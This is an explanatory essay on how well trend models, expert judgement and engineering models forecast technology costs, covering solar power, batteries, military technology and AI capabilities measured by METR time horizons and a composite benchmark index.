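The largest errors in energy cost forecasting came from integrated assessment models, which often contained an experience curve. These models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate, and climate researchers use them to compare climate policies. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

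Over ten years, a decline of 2.6% a year reduces the cost by 23%, and a decline of 6% reduces it by 46%. The actual cost fell by about 80%. The modellers called their results projections rather than forecasts because the results depended on assumed policies. But those assumptions cannot explain the whole error, since even the scenarios with strong climate action and rapid innovation were far too pessimistic.

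Way and colleagues mainly blame the limits that modellers placed on the curves. In these models, more deployment lowers costs and lower costs lead to more deployment, so without limits a model can project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of deployment and set cost floors. Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below those floors. In 2010, other forecasters published a simple experience-curve forecast without such limits, and its figure for 2020 was far more accurate than the projections made at the time with these models or by the International Energy Agency.

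Costs have a physical minimum, so an experience curve cannot continue forever. In the 2021 interview, Gambhir warned that falling prices might reach that minimum. But modellers had set their minimum costs too high, much as the lithography experts had treated the limits of the lenses of the day as physical limits. Many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

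Way and colleagues instead used an experience curve with random shocks and no floor. About a fifth of each year's shock carries over into the next. They used the same fraction for every technology because the individual records are too short to estimate it reliably. Earlier researchers had tested the method with roughly 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies, for horizons of up to 20 years, and the errors closely matched the sizes the theory predicted.

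Way and colleagues then added up the forecast costs of individual technologies to estimate the cost of the whole energy system. The result is a hybrid, a bottom-up estimate of the system that uses trend models to forecast the costs of its main components. In a scenario that mostly replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, the system costs an expected $5.9 trillion in that year, compared with $6.3 trillion if fossil fuels remain dominant. They gave the fast transition about an 80% chance of being cheaper overall.

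The uncertainty about each component is large. Under the fast transition, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Even $40 would be cheap, since many energy sources cost around $100 when the study appeared.

### Which technologies, and how many units?

One objection to these forecasts is that solar power, wind power and batteries are winners chosen after the fact. Way and colleagues write that the costs of most technologies stay roughly flat after inflation. Fast growth does not guarantee falling costs either. In the 1970s, nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar and wind have grown recently, yet its costs rose.

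Their method avoids that mistake because it estimates each technology's rate of improvement from its own record. They also left out several technologies, including the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. But the data probably still contain too few technologies that stopped improving, because products that failed early rarely leave a long series of costs and sales.

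A more serious problem is that the experience curve requires a figure for future production. In their tests on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen with electricity), Way and colleagues gave the model the amounts that companies later deployed, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. Suppose the forecaster expected two doublings of cumulative production and the industry achieved four. At a learning rate of 20%, the forecast would be 64% of the starting cost and the outcome 41%, so even a perfect experience curve would overestimate the cost by 56%.

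Forecasters often extrapolate production as well as cost. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, projected battery prices by fitting exponential growth to either annual or cumulative market size and then applying a learning rate, so one trend model supplied the input to another. Even the historical inputs can be uncertain. For lithium-ion battery output in 2007, China's official annual total is 14% higher than the sum of its monthly figures.

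Way and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing their results as forecasts of cost given a level of deployment. They also repeated the analysis with Moore's law, which needs no deployment figure, and reached similar conclusions. That supports the cost forecasts, but not the claim that faster deployment causes costs to fall faster. Cheaper panels also sell better, so the historical relation between cost and production probably arose partly because falling costs increased production.

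Forecasters must also decide what a single curve should cover. Suppose a hydrogen plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, half for equipment and half for installation, and both have a learning rate of 20%. If four doublings of world production apply to the whole plant, its cost falls to $410. But if installers learn only from projects in their own country, where installations double twice, equipment falls to $205 and installation to $320, for a total of $525. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, found that reasonable choices of this kind can change forecasts substantially even when the learning rate is the same.

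### What engineering models can do

A bottom-up engineering model can show why a product costs what it does, which neither a cost curve nor a survey can do alone. *Battery cost forecasting* (Mauler, Duffner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 53 studies and sorted them by method into experience curves, expert elicitations, combinations of earlier forecasts, and bottom-up models, which add up the cost of a battery's materials and production steps.

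For example, suppose the materials in a battery cell cost $30 per kilogram and each kilogram stores 0.15 kilowatt-hours, so the materials cost $200 per kilowatt-hour. If their price falls to $20 per kilogram and engineers raise storage to 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the cost falls to $80 per kilowatt-hour. The cheaper materials reduce the cost by a factor of 1.5 and the better storage by a factor of 1.67. An experience curve would show only the total decline by a factor of 2.5.

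Such a model can also compare designs that nobody yet sells. Some studies in the review examined solid-state, lithium–sulphur and lithium–air batteries, which companies were still making only in laboratories or pilot plants. Others compared cylindrical with flat-sided cells, or factories in different European countries. A chemist deciding which battery to develop needs this kind of comparison, and a forecaster cannot fit a curve without a production record.

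Engineering models usually cannot predict when a cost will be reached. In the example, the model shows what happens when storage rises to 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, but not whether that will take three years or fifteen. An experience curve can give a date when combined with a production forecast.

These choices produced a wide spread of forecasts. Mauler and colleagues found that published estimates for lithium-ion battery packs in 2030 ranged from below $100 to above $400 per kilowatt-hour. They combined 360 data points into an average path that fell to about $70 in 2050.

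### Battery prices in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, battery prices were already near the bottom of the range forecast for 2030. The average pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour that year, down from $1,474 in 2010, according to McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research company BloombergNEF. This is an average decline of 16% a year. The forecasts above $400 for 2030 were already too high by a factor of almost four.

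Packs for stationary storage, which hold electricity for power grids and other users, were even cheaper. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), a Chinese business report, gives an average price of $89 in 2026 after a 23% rise. The 2025 price was therefore about $72, close to the level that Mauler and colleagues' average path reached only in 2050. The comparison is rough because their figure mainly concerned vehicle batteries and was in older dollars, but it still suggests that most forecasters were much too cautious.

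BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports that pack prices fell by 8% in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive. Manufacturers had too much capacity and competed hard for customers. They were also switching to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheaper and contain no cobalt or nickel. A cost floor calculated for batteries that contain those metals would not apply to lithium iron phosphate batteries.

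EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF expected the decline to continue and forecast a price of $105 for 2026. Prices instead rose 5% to $117. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the previous year's price as $111, which is probably the earlier $108 adjusted for inflation. With the same adjustment, the $105 forecast becomes about $108, which was 8% too low.

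A simple trend would have predicted the 2026 price less accurately than BloombergNEF's analysts did. Extending the average decline of 16% from $111 gives about $93 for 2026, 20% below the actual price. The same method gives about $98 for 2025, which is 9% too low. Both forecasts are too optimistic, whereas the trend's earlier errors were too pessimistic. These are only two annual checks, and an experience curve would have forecast a smaller decline if production growth had slowed.

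The 2026 increase in battery prices was only the second since BloombergNEF's records began in 2010, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026). The first was in 2022, when shortages of important materials were raising the cost of clean energy technologies. The fall in solar power costs had similar interruptions in the mid-2000s and early 2021, when polysilicon, the material for most solar cells, became more expensive. Yet the battery studies that Mauler and colleagues reviewed forecast that costs would keep falling whatever happened to raw materials.

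Materials explain only part of the 2026 price increase. Demand for storage was higher than expected, especially in China, and some lithium iron phosphate cells were in short supply. BloombergNEF's prices also include shipping and tariffs. The average price rose by 16% in North America, where tariffs and local-production rules added to costs, and fell by 4% in Europe. Part of the increase therefore reflects trade policy and a temporary shortage rather than a loss of technical progress.

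Two increases in 16 years are consistent with a cost curve that includes random shocks. In the earlier example, where costs fall by 10% a year on average and a typical shock is also 10%, costs would rise in about one year out of seven. A curve without shocks would forecast a decline every year, so it would give a battery buyer no warning of such increases.

An engineering calculation can help predict costs in the short term. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice-president at the Chinese energy company Envision, estimates that the price of lithium carbonate has fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, and that this alone could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. Manufacturers may keep part of the saving as profit. BloombergNEF expects the average battery pack price to fall again in 2027.

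## What do large samples of past forecasts show about method and time horizon?

In the largest samples, forecasts based on numerical trends came true more often than forecasts based on expert judgement. But forecasters mostly used the two methods for different questions, so the samples do not show that the method caused the difference in accuracy. The effect of looking further ahead is also unclear. Accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years in one sample, but in another it was about the same at ten years as at more than twenty.

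### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Hubbert's peak because it was strikingly right, and early forecasts of the limits of optical lithography because they were strikingly wrong. If 500 analysts each picked a random year in the next 50 for an event that will happen in that period, about ten would pick the right year, and one might become famous for it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly.

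A better method is to collect many forecasts without regard to how they turned out and score them all by the same rule. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did this for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

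The researchers recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, subject and time horizon. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. About 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

According to New Space Economy, analysts in a larger second round in 2012 extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion.

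Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, then commissioned a third round limited to forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts about population, the economy, energy, the environment and technology from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team could check 435 of the forecasts, and 35% of those succeeded under the same 30% rule.

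| Method | Successful forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

### Do trends really beat experts?

Trend forecasts succeeded three times as often as expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, but at least 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer for RAND. The experts' 16% success rate therefore reflects one forecasting exercise. Some of the study's forecasts were also hard to interpret. It predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of many ordinary ones. It also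 predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had had one, the bazooka, since 1942.

The high score for trends also depends heavily on one document. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 19 of the 38 successes with only 28 forecasts. Without it, quantitative trends succeeded in 19 of 52 cases, or 37%, about the same as models. Another trend document, a United Nations study of agriculture, got only two of its ten forecasts right.

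Forecasts from the same document often share assumptions, so 60 forecasts from one panel are much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones. The three rounds are not independent tests either, because the same firm ran them with the same rule and Mullins reused a NASA document from the 2012 sample.

Forecasters also choose a method to suit the question. Trend modellers tend to forecast things that people already measure, such as the population of cities, while experts get questions about machines and medicines that do not exist yet. General immunization, for example, had no past trend to extend. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore come from differences in how hard the questions were.

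The scoring rule also matters because it tests dates. If experts predicted in 1964 that an event would happen by 1984 and it happened in 1995, their forecast counts as a failure because the window closed in 1990. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A planner deciding whether to start a research programme may care more about whether the event will happen than when.

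Experts who foresee a need may not know which design will meet it. Alexey Sukharev, who helped score old Japanese forecasts of transport technology, told HSE, a university in Moscow, that experts had found it hard to predict that battery cars would beat hydrogen ones.

Mullins judged 761 of the 769 forecasts specific enough to assess, but could not check 326 of those for lack of time or reliable information. The overall success rate would have been 20% if all 326 had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. The true rate is probably much closer to the 35% observed among the checked forecasts, but the missing forecasts could easily change the ranking of methods if they were concentrated in one or two methods.

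Mullins also reports that every method did better than a random guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work for Open Philanthropy, was not convinced by that comparison. A random guess is hard to define for a question with no fixed list of answers, and a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things.

A fair test would use both methods to answer the same questions. Meng and colleagues came close to such a test for energy costs, and the models did better than the experts. They compared only six technologies, but the result supports using a trend where a good record exists. The larger samples add little support for this, and they give no reason to distrust experts on questions that have no such record.

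### How much does accuracy fall with distance?

Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years. Success rates were 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The sample contained no forecasts shorter than ten years, so accuracy could still have fallen during the first decade. All three rates are far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts.

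The choice of documents might explain the difference, because Open Philanthropy picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour, while the earlier studies drew on a much broader collection. The wider range of subjects does not explain it, because Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time.

The 30% rule also makes long forecasts easier to get right. It counts a three-year forecast as correct if the date is within about 11 months, and a 20-year forecast if it is within six years. A constant success rate therefore means that date errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast, much as errors do at long range in Farmer and Lafond's formula for cost trends.

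The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts political and economic questions with fixed answers. Their accuracy was closer to chance for forecasts of three to five years than for those of one or two. Muehlhauser notes that the decline was smaller than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that experts know nothing about the world five years ahead.

### The military forecasts for 2020

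Kott and Perconti (2018) found a much higher success rate in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on military technology, an Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists used a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true) to rate each forecast they felt qualified to judge, and the average rating was 0.76.

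The score is probably high mainly because of how Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use. If an author predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and one was on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as correct. It would fail under the 30% rule, because the drone would have had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

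Forecasts can score very low on a stricter test. *Technology Review*, a magazine published by MIT, picked 40 technologies as coming breakthroughs, and only four of them (10%) reached $10 billion in sales, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. Most of the gap between 76% and 10% comes from requiring a large market rather than only a working system.

Kott and Perconti made other choices that affected the military score. They dropped vague statements, which probably raised it, and rewrote hedged forecasts as firm ones, which probably lowered it. They did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. The forecasters also contradicted one another. Two expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles.

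None of the five sources was mainly a trend model, so the study cannot show how trend models compare with other methods. But its results match Fye and colleagues' finding that informed people are fairly good at predicting what engineers will eventually build.

The subject made a large difference. Forecasts about sensors, communications, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar gap in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright attributes this to the steady trends in cost and performance that computing already had by 1967. If so, a method may look good because forecasters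 used it on technologies with steady trends.

### Averaging two forecasts

A forecaster who has both a bottom-up estimate and a trend model does not have to choose between them. Suppose the bottom-up estimate of a region's oil output is 100,000 barrels a day, with a typical error of 10,000, and the trend model gives 120,000, with a typical error of 20,000. Both are unbiased. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which are the squares of the typical errors. In thousands of barrels, the weight on the bottom-up estimate is

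w = (1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 0.8.

The combined forecast is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120, or 104,000 barrels a day. Its typical error is

√(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²) = √80 ≈ 8.9,

or 8,900 barrels, which is better than either forecast alone. Equal weights would give a typical error of 11,200, worse than the bottom-up estimate alone.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both forecasts assume the same oil price, the variance gains an extra term, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × 20 = 32. The typical error then rises to √112 thousand, or about 10,600, barrels. The forecaster would do better to ignore the trend model, because the other forecast alone has a typical error of 10,000 barrels. In general, giving the less accurate forecast a positive weight reduces the error only if the correlation is lower than the smaller typical error divided by the larger one, here 10/20, or 0.5.

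The average of two forecasts lies between them, so if both are too high or both are too low, the average is too. The 2001 chip roadmap and the historical trend both put future clock speeds far too high, because both depended on the assumption that faster transistors would mean faster chips. Expert forecasts and cost curves also both overestimated future costs for most of the energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied.

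Forecasters rarely know the error variances and have to estimate them from past performance. An article in Resources recommends giving more weight to experts whose past ranges were reliable, and combining their whole ranges instead of only their central figures. How forecasts are combined can matter more than who made them. According to IFP, an American think tank, a claim that skilled amateurs had beaten expert analysts by about 30% came from an unpublished study that used a better averaging method for the amateurs. With the same method for both groups, the amateurs' advantage was 10% and not statistically significant.

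Mullins cites research by Armstrong in which groups that reached a judgement together were markedly less accurate than averages of separate judgements. The Delphi method is meant to avoid group pressure by having experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds, but HSE researchers who analysed four national Delphi studies concluded that such surveys often reinforce bias.

### Adjusting a trend for named causes

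Another way to combine the methods is to start from the trend and adjust it only for specific reasons. Suppose a battery pack costs $100 and the trend implies $90 next year. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the government will impose a tariff, which would raise the average price by 10%. The expected increase is 6%, so the adjusted forecast is $95.40. If similar tariffs had already slowed the past decline, the trend would include part of their effect, and the forecaster would be counting that part twice.

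Naming the cause of an adjustment to a forecast lets others check the adjustment later. It would have helped with Hammond and Mackay's curve for British oil, which projected the slump after the Piper Alpha explosion forward. Adjustments made without a named cause can make forecasts worse. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and changed them.

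Experts may also overlook causes outside their own field. A hybrid form of expert elicitation proposed in 2021 therefore alternates between consulting engineers who know the technology and specialists in public policy and product adoption. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This is encouraging because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but wider ranges are not necessarily more accurate, and the pilot did not show that the full procedure improves forecasts.

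Another hybrid method uses experts only for what they can judge well. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each had to be customised, then built an experience curve using the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs for onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The researchers tested only these three technologies, after their costs were known, but the method can forecast costs for a technology with no cost record of its own.

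## How do trend models forecast AI capabilities, and how have they done?

Trend models of AI capabilities usually extrapolate either the length of task that AI systems can complete or an index that combines many tests. Since early 2025, progress has apparently been faster than the best-known forecasts of both kinds. But by May 2026 the tasks used for the task-length trend had become too easy to measure the best models, and AI systems do much worse on real research work than on those tasks.

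### From timed tasks to a trend line

Most AI tests give a score between 0% and 100%, so any trend in scores must flatten near the top. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this by measuring a *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the results with software.

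Next, METR fits a success curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is an hour, and its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

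The last step is the trend model. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date d and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + bd.

If a capability grows exponentially at rate b, its doubling time is ln 2 / b. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

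A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

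### Extending the line to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a one-hour horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach it (log₂ 167 ≈ 7.4). That takes about 52 months at seven months per doubling, or about 30 months at four months per doubling.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From that starting point, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2029 at the slower rate, or in August 2027 at the faster one. An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the rate. If the true starting horizon was only half an hour, the forecast date would be just one doubling time later.

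METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The forecast was conditional on the results carrying over to real software work. The paper also said that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

### The forecast against later models

The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes. The first three measurements come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR corrected a modelling error in March 2026, so the first three figures may have changed slightly.

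| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 min | 80 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 min | 153 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 min | 284 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 min | 430 min | about 720 min (318–3,960) |

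The seven-month line is below the entire range for each of the four models, and by February 2026 the measured horizon was about four times the forecast. The four-month line is inside every range but below every central figure. METR ran all four models on the same tasks, so these tests are not independent. The starting point is also uncertain, but even from 106 minutes, the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's range, the seven-month line reaches only 327 minutes by February 2026.

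Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were still too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but forecast 24 hours instead, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

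The latest doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. On the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, though the last figure rests on the fewest models. The acceleration was already visible in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. News coverage in November 2026 still used four months, which is reasonable for the years since 2023.

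A forecast about a narrower ability failed sooner. Researchers had measured time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes within months of that forecast.

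### When models outrun the longest tasks

A model's horizon is easy to estimate if the model solves most short tasks and fails most long ones. Once it solves most of the long ones too, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve.

The larger METR set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 21 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25. Luck typically shifts such a count by two or three, so the test can barely detect a doubling of the horizon. The human times for these long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and had estimated the rest.

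In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even this larger set as "now nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore cannot show precisely how far the horizon has grown since then.

METR responded by publishing an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Such tests are expensive to build because timing one person on a 167-hour task takes a month of skilled work. Other AI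 tests also hit a ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that leading benchmarks often do so within two years of release.

### One scale for many tests

A composite index gets around the ceiling of any single test by linking easy tests to hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests. They assumed that

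score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both. The zero point is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of an old test called WinoGrande.

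On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4o would score 33% and GPT-5 88%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The index also gives a rough translation into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

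horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

to models that METR had measured. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, between METR's older estimate of 138 minutes and its newer one of 214. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling about every four months. The index agreed well with METR's measurements (r² was 0.85), so it supports the faster of the two doubling times. The two measures share some of the same models and reward similar skills, however, so this is only partly independent support.

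Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which Ho and colleagues translated into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours of human work, so these seem to be weeks of 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is closer to a year.

That line now looks too slow as well. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which METR used to assess progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier moved at 1.1 units a year, the 1.65-unit gain forecast for October 2028 would arrive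 by April 2027.

This evidence comes from one company, and outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The index also combines many skills into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A forecast of the index therefore predicts any particular skill poorly. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because few models have done well on them yet.

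### Exponential or S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that had led the field when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

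Newer models have exceeded the simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues used. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which their curve places in mid-2025. The best models at that time had horizons of around 100 minutes in their data, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 720 minutes, and even the bottom of its range was 318. METR's newer tasks account for some of the difference, since they raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% gives only 310 minutes, which is still below Opus 4.6's range.

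Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which separates a system's basic ability from its *reasoning*, the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do in 2024. In simplified form,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. After June 2026 each component could at most double again, so the horizon could grow by less than a factor of four.

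That prediction is harder to test, because METR's measurements had become unreliable a month before the expected turning point. METR's November update counts against it, since some capabilities were still growing exponentially on longer tasks. But growth only starts to slow at an inflection point, and five months is too soon to see much difference.

The way Ge and colleagues measured fit also favoured the S-curve. They calculated mean squared error in minutes, getting 27 for the simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. On this measure, a 10-minute error counts the same whether a model's horizon is three hours (an error of about 6%) or five minutes (200%), so the few longest horizons largely determine the result. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous,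 partly because the curves were fitted by minimising different errors.

METR objects that forecasters cannot reliably infer a logistic curve's ceiling from its rising part, the problem Hubbert faced with early oil data. For the same reason, forecasters cannot rule out a nearby ceiling.

Ge and colleagues make a better argument about causes. They prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and each follows its own S-curve, their combined effect can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve flattens. Optical lithography improved in much this way. On this view, extending METR's line means assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer their own.

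Part of the dispute is about the choice of scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so the same progress can appear to accelerate sharply or to stall depending on the scale. For example, a straight line on the Rosetta Stone index is an exponential in hours. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting something concrete, such as the date when a model will complete half of a specified set of month-long tasks.

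### How much the tasks matter

The choice of tasks affects the horizon much more than it affects the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* repeated the exercise with a different set of machine-learning problems, using a language model to estimate how long people would need to solve them. The doubling time was 4.8 months, close to METR's. But the horizons were longer, at 38 hours for Opus 4.6 and 24 minutes for GPT-4, while METR's estimates were 12 hours and about 4 minutes. At a doubling every 4.8 months, the difference for Opus 4.6 is eight months of progress.

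Errors in the human times have a similar effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.

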